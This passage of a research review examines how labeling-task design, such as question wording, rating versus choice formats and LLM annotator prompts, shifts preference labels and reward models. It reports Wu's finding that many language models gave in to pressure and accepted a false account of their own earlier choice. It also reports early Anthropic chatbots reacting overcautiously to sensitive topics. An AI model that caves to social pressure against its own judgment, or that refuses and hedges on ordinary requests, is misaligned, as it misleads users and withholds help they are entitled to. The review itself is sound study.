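where $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the average total the van would earn if it made move $a_t$ from square $s_t$ and drove perfectly afterwards. A van that takes a reckless tunnel and comes out next to its destination has high regret despite the happy result. The researchers compared regret with the change in expected return, $\text{return}(p) + V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start})$, which does count luck.

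Neither question significantly shifted choices towards its target. The match rose from 67.8% to 69.4% for the change in expected return and fell from 65.9% to 61.2% for regret. But the question aimed at the change in expected return made choices significantly more likely under the regret assumption (p < 0.01). This could be chance, given the number of comparisons. If it's real, people read the question differently from how the researchers meant it. That is a good reason to test a new wording on a few annotators and ask them what they think it means.

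### Fitting people to the algorithm

One could object that a reward function is supposed to capture what people want, so if the algorithm misunderstands them, the developer should fix the algorithm and not retrain the people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their underlying rewards into a choice, not what people value. They add that even a perfect description of human choices might be a poor basis for learning, because another way of choosing could allow a simpler algorithm or require less data.

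The results partly support the reply, because each group's choices fit its own target best. If the training had only taught people more about the payoffs, their choices should have fit both assumptions better. But the rewards stayed fixed mainly because the researchers had chosen them, taught them to participants and excluded people who didn't know them. People who judge a chatbot's political advice bring their own values, and no quiz can show whether training has changed those values.

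People trained to answer according to partial return often disagreed with the rule they had learned. When asked how often they agreed with it, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for people trained to answer according to regret.

The objection is therefore much stronger against partial return than against regret. The regret question, "Which path reflects better decision-making?", is about something the owner of a delivery van wants to know. It arguably makes a vague question clearer, as a good questionnaire should. The partial return question, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", requires people to ignore where the van is heading because the algorithm is supposed to account for that later. This is fine if the algorithm does so, but in the training experiment it often failed.

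### From vans to chatbots

The choice between partial return and regret makes no difference to most chatbot training, which treats each response as a single move that ends the game. The chatbot can't earn anything afterwards, so $V^*(\text{end})$ is zero. Both responses also start from the same prompt, so

$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = r(A) - r(B)$$

and the two assumptions predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their methods to be most useful for longer tasks. Suppose an annotator compares the first ten steps of two coding agents. One has fixed several small errors, while the other has fixed none but has found the bug that causes them. A question about immediate outcomes favors the first agent and a question about decision-making favors the second, just as with the coin and the goal.

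For single responses, the experiments mainly support the more general idea that people who know exactly what they want can still choose differently depending on the question. An annotator asked "Which response do you prefer?" has to decide whether to reward a pleasant answer or one that will still seem useful tomorrow. But these experiments can't show how large the effect would be for text, since a question about vans might be easier or harder to reinterpret than one about helpfulness.

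Chatbot developers also lack the true rewards they would need to test which wording is better. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend consistency checks, but these can't replace true rewards because, as the researchers point out, they can't detect when people are answering different questions. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency test, but a reward model trained on their choices would learn a mixture that neither wants.

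A partial substitute would be tasks with outcomes that someone can check later. Groups of annotators could compare programs, with each group answering a different question, without seeing the results of hidden tests. Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's choices and count how often the programs it selects pass the tests. This would measure only correctness, and an independent check is much harder to find for advice or tone.

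### When annotators miss a swapped answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues as evidence that people construct preferences while answering, and argues that chatbot training doesn't account for this. Wu's own study tests choice blindness (people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another) and doesn't vary the question.

Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. In 182 of these 200 cases (91%), the participant didn't mention the swap in their reason.

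In one case, a participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

That example makes the result look more dramatic than it is. Language models sorted the reasons by content, with some human checking. Only 21% of the reasons clearly referred to the swapped response, while 34.5% described the response the person had actually chosen. Another 35.5% were too vague to attribute to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Many participants evidently remembered their choice, and some may have noticed the swap without reporting it. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

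The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because an annotation project records the first click and nobody swaps it afterwards. A person can have a real reason for a choice and still fail to notice, a moment later, that the text has changed. A more relevant result for training is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

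Wu also cites research in which experimenters secretly reversed people's choices between faces, and those people's later choices were consistent with the reversal. If that happens in annotation, asking for a preference can change it. The claim that the underlying rewards stay fixed would then be harder to defend outside a game with known payoffs.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models by calmly telling them that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some apparently noticed the error just by rereading their own reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only a label, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models gave in far more often when told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, with a median rate of about 91% among the thirteen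 models with usable data.

Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's existing pairs, not on the participants' choices, and flipped some of the labels at random. With 30% of labels flipped, the accuracy of a model with 86 million parameters at picking the preferred response fell by only 4.5 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. For this model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%.

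The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this difference. Random errors, like those of annotators who sometimes pick the left-hand response in shuffled pairs, shrink the gap between two responses but leave the preferred one ahead. In practice, accuracy falls a little because the model has limited data and some pairs are close. Wu is right that a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss the weaker signal, but a model that keeps nearly all of its accuracy still puts most pairs in the right order.

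Wu also used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on clean labels scored the selected responses, which biases the comparison toward models similar to it. By its scores, selecting with the clean-label model improved the responses by 0.335. Selecting with the model trained with half of the labels flipped didn't improve them at all, which was unavoidable because flipping half of the labels at random leaves nothing to learn. But that model's own scores kept rising as it selected from more responses, so a developer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the responses were improving.

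The kind of error mattered more than the number. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Wu argues that choice blindness is most common on close pairs, which would make it especially harmful. However, Wu's evidence for that pattern comes from the language models, and Wu counts a preference as "weak" when the model disagreed with the human label, which isn't the same as being unsure.

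Changing the preference question is unlikely to flip choices at random. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked about immediate outcomes, the match with partial return rose by about 10 points, so at least a tenth of the choices must have differed from the control group's. If the wording caused this difference, rather than the particular nine people asked, it would consistently favor paths with quick rewards. Such a bias can reverse the order of two responses, so Wu's test of random flips can't show how much damage it would do.

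## Comparisons made by model developers

Companies that build reward models collect far more labels than most academic researchers can afford, and they train much larger models on them. Some publish comparisons of different ways to collect labels. Their main aim is a better model, so they often change several things at once and keep whatever works.

### Giving annotators more information

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Skywork AI cleaned up 40 million pairs of chatbot responses from public datasets. Each pair already had a label for the preferred response, but many labels were poor. Annotators rechecked some pairs, and language models rechecked many more.

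In one experiment, the same annotators worked under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. In the second, they also saw notes written by language models, which gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, the qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. The third was the company's full protocol, which added search engines and chatbots. Annotators had to search the web when a task involved checking facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves.

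| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus generated notes | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The scores are averages over public test sets for reward models. The results table doesn't list the test sets, but the starting score matches an average over six test sets reported elsewhere in the paper. The score on each test set is roughly the percentage of items on which the reward model rates the right response highest.

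The six benchmarks differ in what counts as the right response. In PPE Preference, it is the one preferred by a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with checkable answers. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices a small planted error, even when the wrong response is longer or better formatted. RMB starts from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't break down the 3.2-point gain by benchmark. Since each benchmark counts equally, the gain could be 3.2 points on all six, or about 19 points on one and nothing on the others.

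Each condition used a different set of pairs so annotators couldn't rely on their memory of earlier answers. The researchers matched the sets by type of task, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, they trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

If three equally good sets typically span 0.6 points, as this check suggests, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The first gain of 0.4 points is smaller than that, and the further 0.7 points from the notes are only slightly larger. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are about four times that standard deviation, so they are hard to explain by the choice of pairs. But the check doesn't cover inconsistency in the new labels. The paper also doesn't give the order of the conditions, so practice could have helped the later ones.

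### Why this says little about question design

Annotators in all three conditions had to decide which response was better, but how much they knew when deciding differed between conditions. Suppose both responses contain a plausible Python function, but one crashes when the input is empty. An annotator who runs the code will find the crash, but rewording the question "Which response is better?" would not reveal it. Several of the benchmarks reward this kind of correctness.

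The notes come closer to changing the question, because they specify which qualities annotators should count. This makes the task more prescriptive, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge could hide minority preferences. But the notes' separate effect was 0.7 points, which might be due to chance.

The notes may also have suggested which label to choose. Language models wrote them with access to both responses and apparently to the existing label. A guideline such as "prefer the response that gives the exact date" is nearly a suggested label, and Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions strongly influence annotators. To save time, the company also had language models mark many responses as correct or incorrect before annotators saw them. If annotators moved closer to the language models' judgments, their labels would fit a benchmark like RMB better even if the labels were no better.

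Annotators without language models matched the final human-verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Ordinary disagreement, rather than mistakes that the tools correct, probably accounts for much of the 19% mismatch on objective pairs. Annotators disagreed with the final labels more often on subjective pairs, even though the tools should matter less there because there is less to look up.

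The comparison still suggests that letting annotators check facts improves a reward model more than asking them to judge unaided. It doesn't show which part of the protocol helped, because search, chatbots and more detailed rules for each type of task were introduced at the same time.

### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

Nvidia ran a comparison much closer to question design. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated two responses on five qualities, including helpfulness, using five-point scales. They then compared the two responses on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and explained their choice. The scale had six steps and no tie option, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice. They could also use a seventh option to mark neither response as valid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

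The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One kind learned to predict the ratings. The other learned from the choices, either with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss or with a version that uses the strength of the preference:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a comparison labeled "much better" has the same influence as three copies of one labeled "slightly better".

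| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The researchers then raised the last model's score to 94.1 by moving its parameters further in the direction that training on the choices had moved them. They chose how far to move them after trying more than twenty values, which makes the extra 0.4 points less impressive.

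Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels "does not matter too much" as long as the training uses all the information in them. The best model trained on ratings alone and the best trained on choices alone differ by 0.3 points. With 2,985 test items, a score near 93 has a standard error of about half a point, so the experiment found no difference between the two formats.

But leaving out the strength of people's choices made more difference than whether they gave ratings or choices. The same choices gave 91.5 without their strength and 92.7 with it. A developer who offers only two buttons doesn't collect the strength and can only train the weaker model. That would be an effect of the task's design, although the experiment didn't include a two-button screen, and people might choose differently on one.

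The design may also understate the effect of the format, because the annotators had just rated both responses when they chose between them. Someone who had given response A a 4 and response B a 3 would contradict herself by choosing B. After filtering and averaging, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of the choice at 0.90, a much closer match than Bansal and colleagues found between ratings and choices from separate groups. Nvidia would have needed a second group that chose before rating to learn whether the ratings influenced the choices.

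The choices captured differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This fits the higher score of the model trained on both ratings and choices. But that model also learned from more judgments, so a second round of ratings might have helped just as much. The written explanations were less useful. A model trained to write an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

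The filtering also explains the dataset's high agreement. The original choices had a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar choices for each pair and removed pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. These steps may well produce better training data, but the final figure doesn't show that annotators found it easy to answer the question consistently.

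### What the benchmark measures

A one-point difference on RewardBench can reflect where the test labels came from. Nvidia's best model scored 85.7 in the benchmark's hardest chat category, while an earlier Skywork model scored 91.4. On the parts of that category with human test labels, the two models were within 2.2 points. On the parts that relied on GPT-4's judgments, Nvidia's model was 11 to 19 points behind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model did better on those parts because its training data included GPT-4's judgments.

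If so, the source of the test labels mattered far more than whether Nvidia trained on ratings or choices. The same problem could affect the later Skywork comparison, because its annotators could use GPT-4o, among other tools.

RewardBench has also become too easy. Liu and colleagues found that when models' scores on it rose from about 80 to above 90, their scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently rise. Nvidia's comparison of formats relies on this one benchmark, so it would be worth repeating with harder benchmarks.

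### Later versions of Nvidia's dataset

Nvidia's next version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), kept the same question and answer options but expanded the data to more than 40,000 pairs, with specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but, unlike Skywork's, were not allowed to use language models.

Annotators hired through two companies used the same answer options differently. Those from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and code pairs, mostly called one response "better". Those from Translated, who judged the multilingual pairs, more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of conversations.

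Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, who mostly gave mild judgments, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT. Whatever its cause, the difference would affect training with the strength-weighted loss, which gives "better" twice the influence of "slightly better".

The reward model trained on the English labels (general, science and code) and the one trained on the multilingual labels both picked a good short response over a bad short one about 85% of the time. When the bad response was long, the English model's success rate fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. This gap of 18.5 points is far larger than any difference in the Skywork experiment. But the two sets of labels came from different vendors, languages, prompts and instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the instrument.

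Annotators judging code had instructions to consider whether it had enough comments and followed a standard style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these labels was worse at judging code than one trained only on the science labels, scoring 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench and 54.8% against 66.7% on JudgeBench. Both benchmarks count only whether the code is correct. The researchers think the instructions may explain the low scores. This is plausible, but they had no group that judged the same code without the instructions about style. The JudgeBench percentages also imply a test of only 42 coding questions, so the gap there is five questions.

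### Turning written feedback into yes/no labels

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried a different format on nearly the same material. Annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each response, and a language model turned it into yes/no judgments on specific principles, such as "clarity: yes" or "accuracy of information: no". The paper argues that people disagree less about whether a response is concise than about what a rating of 3 or 4 means.

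They dropped principles that were only partly satisfied and kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something similar. This reduced the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, at least two of three volunteers agreed with the extracted judgment 88.9% of the time.

The paper reports that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on preferences for the same prompts and responses. This doesn't show that yes/no questions work better for annotators than pairwise choices, because no annotator answered the yes/no questions. Annotators wrote free-form feedback, which a language model and several filters turned into labels. The reward models also had different tasks: one kind evaluated whether a response satisfied a stated principle, and the other gave the response an overall score.

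### What developers disclose

Nvidia published its answer options, guidelines, vendors and filtering rules, so outsiders can question its explanations. Similar information about deployed chatbots is harder to find. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (documents that describe a model and its safety tests) and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They treat training from human feedback as partly a survey and partly content moderation, because it collects people's judgments and determines what a chatbot may say.

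They conclude that OpenAI and others fall short of survey standards in how they define the quality being measured, choose the population of annotators, combine the answers and interpret the results. Developers define good behavior in the annotators' instructions, then filter out or average away much of the remaining disagreement. In their view, companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a deployed chatbot reflects people's differing values.

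Their document review covers only OpenAI, so it can't show which details Anthropic or Google publish about their current models. OpenAI's labels may still be good, because a company can run careful experiments on its labeling screens and keep the results private. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring specialists to produce labels in 2025, so human labels still mattered to the leading companies that year.

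Anthropic's researchers reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that early versions of their chatbot gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this partly to how they had collected the data. The models had never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request looked like beyond the first turn of a conversation. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more prompts about helpfulness in training, which changed the mix of data but not the labeling screen.

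To test the labeling screen used for a current chatbot, outside researchers would need the exact question, answer options, instructions, and rules for ties and disagreements. They could run the test on public prompts, so they wouldn't need private conversations.

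## The same tests with language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labeling that people used to do. A model's annotation instrument is its prompt, which contains the instructions, the question, the answer options and one or more items. Experiments on prompts are cheap, and a researcher can easily give the same model the same prompt twice, which provides a baseline that most experiments with human annotators lack.

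### Survey biases and typing errors

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models react to question design the way survey respondents do. They rewrote opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys to trigger five known biases, for example by turning neutral questions into leading ones ("Wouldn't you agree that...?"), reversing the answer options or replacing "allow" with "forbid". They had nine models answer each version 50 times, then averaged the change in the relevant answer over all the questions.

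A model's answers might change just because it reacts to any change in the text. The researchers therefore also made versions with typing errors, swapped letters or scrambled words, which don't normally change people's answers. They looked for models whose answers shifted in the same direction as people's when the question changed, but didn't shift in response to these errors. They used 2,578 pairs of questions in all. The table shows the results for leading questions, in percentage points.

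| Model | Leading question | Typing errors | Swapped letters | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | −2.4 | −3.3 | −3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | −11.7 | −19.1 | −28.7 |

GPT-3.5's rise of 5.5 points is weak evidence of a human-like tendency to agree, because bad spelling changed the same answer two to five times as much. Llama 2 70B's rise is better evidence, because none of its spelling effects in the table was significant.

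No model showed all five human biases. However, the control detects only shifts in a consistent direction. If typing errors moved half the questions up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, the average change would be zero and the model would look stable.

People are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it, but the three basic Llama 2 models were 42 to 60 points more willing to forbid. A tendency to choose the first option, or the word "yes", would explain this. Both versions of each question listed "A. Yes" and "B. No", so a model with that tendency would answer yes to allowing something and also to forbidding it. Some of the 40 question pairs also differed in more than the verb. For example, one question asked about advertisers using facial recognition, while its partner asked about employers using it to track attendance.

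Llama 2's chat versions, which were trained with human feedback, showed no significant forbid/allow effect. But bad spelling affected them 81% more on average.

### Definitions, scores and explanations

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) studied labeling rather than opinion questions in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. They wrote up to 16 prompts for each of four tasks by combining four choices: whether to include definitions, whether to ask for a label or a numerical score, whether to ask for an explanation, and whether to shorten the prompt. Three models (ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the small Falcon 7B) produced 362,928 labels.

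Asking ChatGPT for scores lowered its accuracy on all four tasks. Its accuracy at judging whether a tweet supports a rumor fell from 70% to 53%. Giving it definitions raised its accuracy from 53% to 68% at identifying how news headlines frame gun violence, and from 69% to 73% at detecting toxic comments.

Asking for an explanation had the most striking effect. ChatGPT called 20% of film reviews neutral when it wasn't asked to explain its labels and 54% when it was, while human annotators had called 18% neutral. Its accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. Atreja and colleagues don't know why. They deleted everything after the word "explanation" before reading the labels, so ChatGPT apparently tended to give its label first. A model writes its answer in order, so in those cases the request must have changed the label, because the explanation hadn't been written yet.

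Some of the accuracy figures are misleading. In the rumor task, 84% of the tweets had the label "comment", so a program that always answered "comment" would have beaten all three models. A prompt can therefore raise accuracy just by making a model choose the most common label more often. The figures also leave out unusable answers. PaLM 2's measured accuracy on headlines was 62% without definitions and 76% with them, but the share of its answers that were usable fell from 40% to less than 1%.

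Researchers at Caltech found that models label more accurately when what they have already learned about a concept matches the dataset's definition. When it doesn't match, a better prompt often fails to correct their mistakes. Survey respondents may make the same mistakes, but because they skipped the definition.

### Twelve prompts for the same tweets

Reiter and colleagues ran the closest equivalent to the five-layout experiment, using the same 3,000 tweets. Their 12 prompts used the same definitions but varied whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Seven models labeled every tweet three times with each prompt.

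Median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 when a model repeated the same prompt and 0.76 when the prompt changed, so changing the prompt altered labels well beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. The share of tweets labeled hateful ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and prompt. The choice of model accounted for much of that range, with averages from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

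Reiter and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to task design than people are. Across the prompts that didn't ask for confidence, the percentage of offensive labels had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, 1.4 times the figure for people across the five layouts. For hate speech, the standard deviation was 5.1 points, 1.9 times the human figure.

Much of the difference for offensive language comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Showing six tweets at once lowered its share of offensive labels by 20 points, but no other model's by more than 6. A rough calculation from the published effects, ignoring interactions between them, gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points without that model, below the human 3.3. For hate speech, the other models would vary more than people, at about 3.8 points compared with 2.7. GPT-5.4 alone would vary by about 1 point for offensive language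 and 2 for hate speech.

The paper also reports that asking about both categories together lowers people's use of the "offensive" label by 6.0 points but raises the models' by 2.7. However, people saw a checklist and could overlook an option, whereas the models had to answer explicitly for each category. That difference in design, rather than the kind of annotator, may explain the opposite results.

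A model's low stated confidence in a tweet's label was a good sign that the label would change with the prompt. For GPT-5.4, stated confidence separated the tweets whose labels changed from the rest with a ROC-AUC of 0.93. That makes it more useful than the paper suggests, though Reiter and colleagues argue that it can't replace a comparison of prompts, partly because asking for it changes the labels. A developer could use it to find labels that depend on the prompt, but it wouldn't show whether another prompt would lead to more or fewer tweets being labeled hateful.

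### Hundreds of items at once

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the model reads the instructions only once. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how this affects accuracy, using eight models and 3,962 tweets that trained research assistants had labeled. Six models lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy when the number of tweets per prompt rose from 1 to 100. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt, partly because they returned answers that the software couldn't read.

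The researchers also varied how many questions the model answered about each tweet. Most models scored 1.6 to 6.1 points lower with 25 questions than with one. To test whether the prompt's length caused the drop, the researchers wrote a four-question prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-question prompt. Models did as well with it as with the ordinary four-question prompt, so the drop came from the extra questions rather than the extra length.

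A model's accuracy can stay the same even when the percentage of items it assigns to each label changes. If a model misses ten more hateful tweets but wrongly flags ten fewer harmless ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but it labels 20 fewer tweets as hateful.

*Navigating the Prompt Space* found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were most accurate with more than one text per prompt in over half of the configurations. This is weak evidence that larger batches help, because the experiment compared five batch sizes. If size made no difference, a batch of more than one text would still be most accurate about four-fifths of the time.

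### The order and names of the options

Small models can react strongly to a change that should be trivial. *Safety-Flag* (2026) had models decide whether to flag content, then swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one test set, Llama 3.1 8B's false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33%. On a second, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed 46% of the content it should have flagged, up from 6%. Rewording the policy without swapping the letters barely affected Gemma on the second test set, but it cut Llama's false alarm rate on the first from 97% to 49%.

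A newer and larger model was much more consistent. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the answer options changed 0% to 2.4% of the labels from a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters. The three test sets had only 58 to 106 items, so 2.4% is two items. The tasks were also easier, with accuracy above 96%, and a model's answer is less likely to depend on position when the model is confident.

Rewording may matter less for strong models too. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) compared GPT's labels with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found that their carefully built prompts gave much the same results as simple ones. (Asirvatham works at OpenAI, and Mokski did the work there.) This finding is compatible with that of Reiter and colleagues, who kept the wording fixed and changed the structure of the task.

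The kind of task probably matters as well. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels varied across prompts with the same meaning when the task required interpretation, but were fairly stable when it depended on outside knowledge. Survey researchers would expect the same pattern in labels from people.

### When the labels test a hypothesis

Social scientists often use labels to compare groups, for example to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined how often the choice of model and prompt changes the answer. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models with 199 prompts, covering 37 tasks from published studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels, and counted an error when the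 conclusions differed:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{\text{false positives} + \text{misses} + \text{reversals}}{2}$$

False positives are a share of the hypotheses for which the human labels don't differ significantly, while misses and reversals are shares of the hypotheses for which they do. Dividing the sum of the three rates by two gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight. For GPT-4o, the risk was (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%)/2, or about 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, only slightly below the 53% that random labels would give.

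Some of these mistakes are minor. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the result is a miss under the formula, although the two p-values are nearly the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

A researcher who tried enough combinations of model and prompt could find a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had none in the human labels. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

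Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, but wording could still matter. Their analysis recorded only whether a prompt included examples and how detailed it was, so it would barely detect the effect of a rewording that flipped some conclusions one way and some the other. The analysis also adjusted for accuracy, which a good prompt can improve, and explained only 15% of the total variation in errors.

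A prompt that produces a false result with one model often won't do so with the next. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on seven configurations that had produced a false finding with an earlier model. Six of them failed to reproduce it with the first eligible model released afterward.

### Why results for people and models don't transfer

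Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in a model. If each tweet arrives in a separate prompt, the model labels the 3,000th in the same state as the first, and the previous tweet can't influence it. Putting many tweets in one prompt can lower accuracy and bring back context effects, but a rest break wouldn't help. A model also isn't paid by the item. People accept suggested labels partly because correcting them takes effort, so if a model accepts them too, the cause must be different.

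The order of the options can affect both people and language models, but probably through different mechanisms. A person may stop reading at the first acceptable answer, while a model processes the whole list but may have learned to favor the letter A. Most language models also process text in one direction, so when the options come before a passage, the model's representations of them can't include information from the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested whether models do worse with that arrangement because they forget the options while reading a long passage. The models recalled the options at least as well as when the passage came first, which rules out forgetting as the main cause.

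Results from language models don't transfer to people either. Scrambled letters changed GPT-3.5's answers by up to 29 points, but that doesn't show that a typing error in the instructions would affect human annotators as much. A developer who tests a labeling screen on a language model may miss problems that human annotators would have and fix others that affect only the model.

### Training on the labels

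No published study seems to have trained classifiers on labels from differently worded prompts while keeping everything else the same. Bansal and colleagues came closest when they trained reward models on GPT-3.5's conflicting ratings and choices, but the rating and choice prompts differed in several ways.

Other studies cover part of the question. *PromptPack* (2026) varied the batch size and prompt format for four models that annotated items for a recommendation system, then measured how well the system retrieved items. For one model, ROC-AUC stayed between 0.641 and 0.648 across batch sizes, while a more complex format lowered it to 0.618. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) had a model list several possible labels for each text and trained a small classifier to identify the right one. This worked better than existing methods, but it changed the answer format and the training method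 together. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compared model labels with correct labels but did not compare prompts. Filtering out uncertain labels or combining several labels per text recovered only 60% to 75% of the performance that classifiers lost by training on model labels.

Task design may affect classifiers more when the labels come from a language model than when they come from people. Hundreds of annotators read the same instructions in different ways, and a classifier averages over their readings, whereas a single model applies one reading to every item. If a prompt leads the model to treat all insults as hate speech, the labels will be consistent and easy to learn, and the classifier will probably learn the mistake.

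This would be cheap to test. Reiter and colleagues have published their labels, and they paid at most about $14 per prompt design to have GPT-5.4 label all 3,000 tweets three times.

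## How large the effects are and how well they replicate

Most experiments on labeling tasks have no known replication, and they report effects in different units. The table lists the main results. "None known" in the last column means that nobody appears to have published a replication, although someone may have tried one.

| Study | Feature varied | Sample | Shift in labels | Shift in a trained model | Repeats |
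|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* | Which question came first | 1,007 people, 20 tweets | 39.3% to 46.6% hate speech | None trained | Same team in 2023, with changes |
| The same experiment | Previous tweet | 1,007 people, 20 tweets | 33% to 51% hate speech | None trained | Related tests by others |
| Kern and colleagues | Five layouts | 917 people, 3,000 tweets | 26.8% to 33.5% hate speech, 51.6% to 59.0% offensive | 2.3 and 3.0 points of balanced accuracy | None known with people |
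| Ross and colleagues | Definition or none | 56 people, 20 tweets | 40.3% to 32.6% hate speech (p = 0.26) | None trained | None known |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Features or rules | 3,373 people, 8,000 items | Up to 20 points more violations | Loss equal to flipping 20% to 40% of training labels | None known |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Suggested labels | 410 people, 200 excerpts | Majorities chose 40% of the suggestions unaided, 81% to 87% when they saw them | None trained | Same team, another model and city |
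| *Bias in the Loop* | Having to type a correction | 2,784 people, ten tables each | 66% to 68% handled correctly | None trained | None known |
| Bansal and colleagues | Ratings or choices | 26 people, 500 pairs | Formats disagreed on 59% of pairs | 39.2% and 45.1% wins | Other teams, other responses |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Ratings or choices | Three to five people for most pairs | Correlation of 0.90 between formats | 93.0 and 92.7 on RewardBench | Other teams, other responses |
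| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Preference question | 18 people | 54.8% to 65.2% of choices fit partial return | Near-optimal driving more often | Same team, new questions, no clear shift |
| Reiter and colleagues | Prompt design | Seven language models, 3,000 tweets | Standard deviation of 5.1 points for hate speech | None trained | None known |

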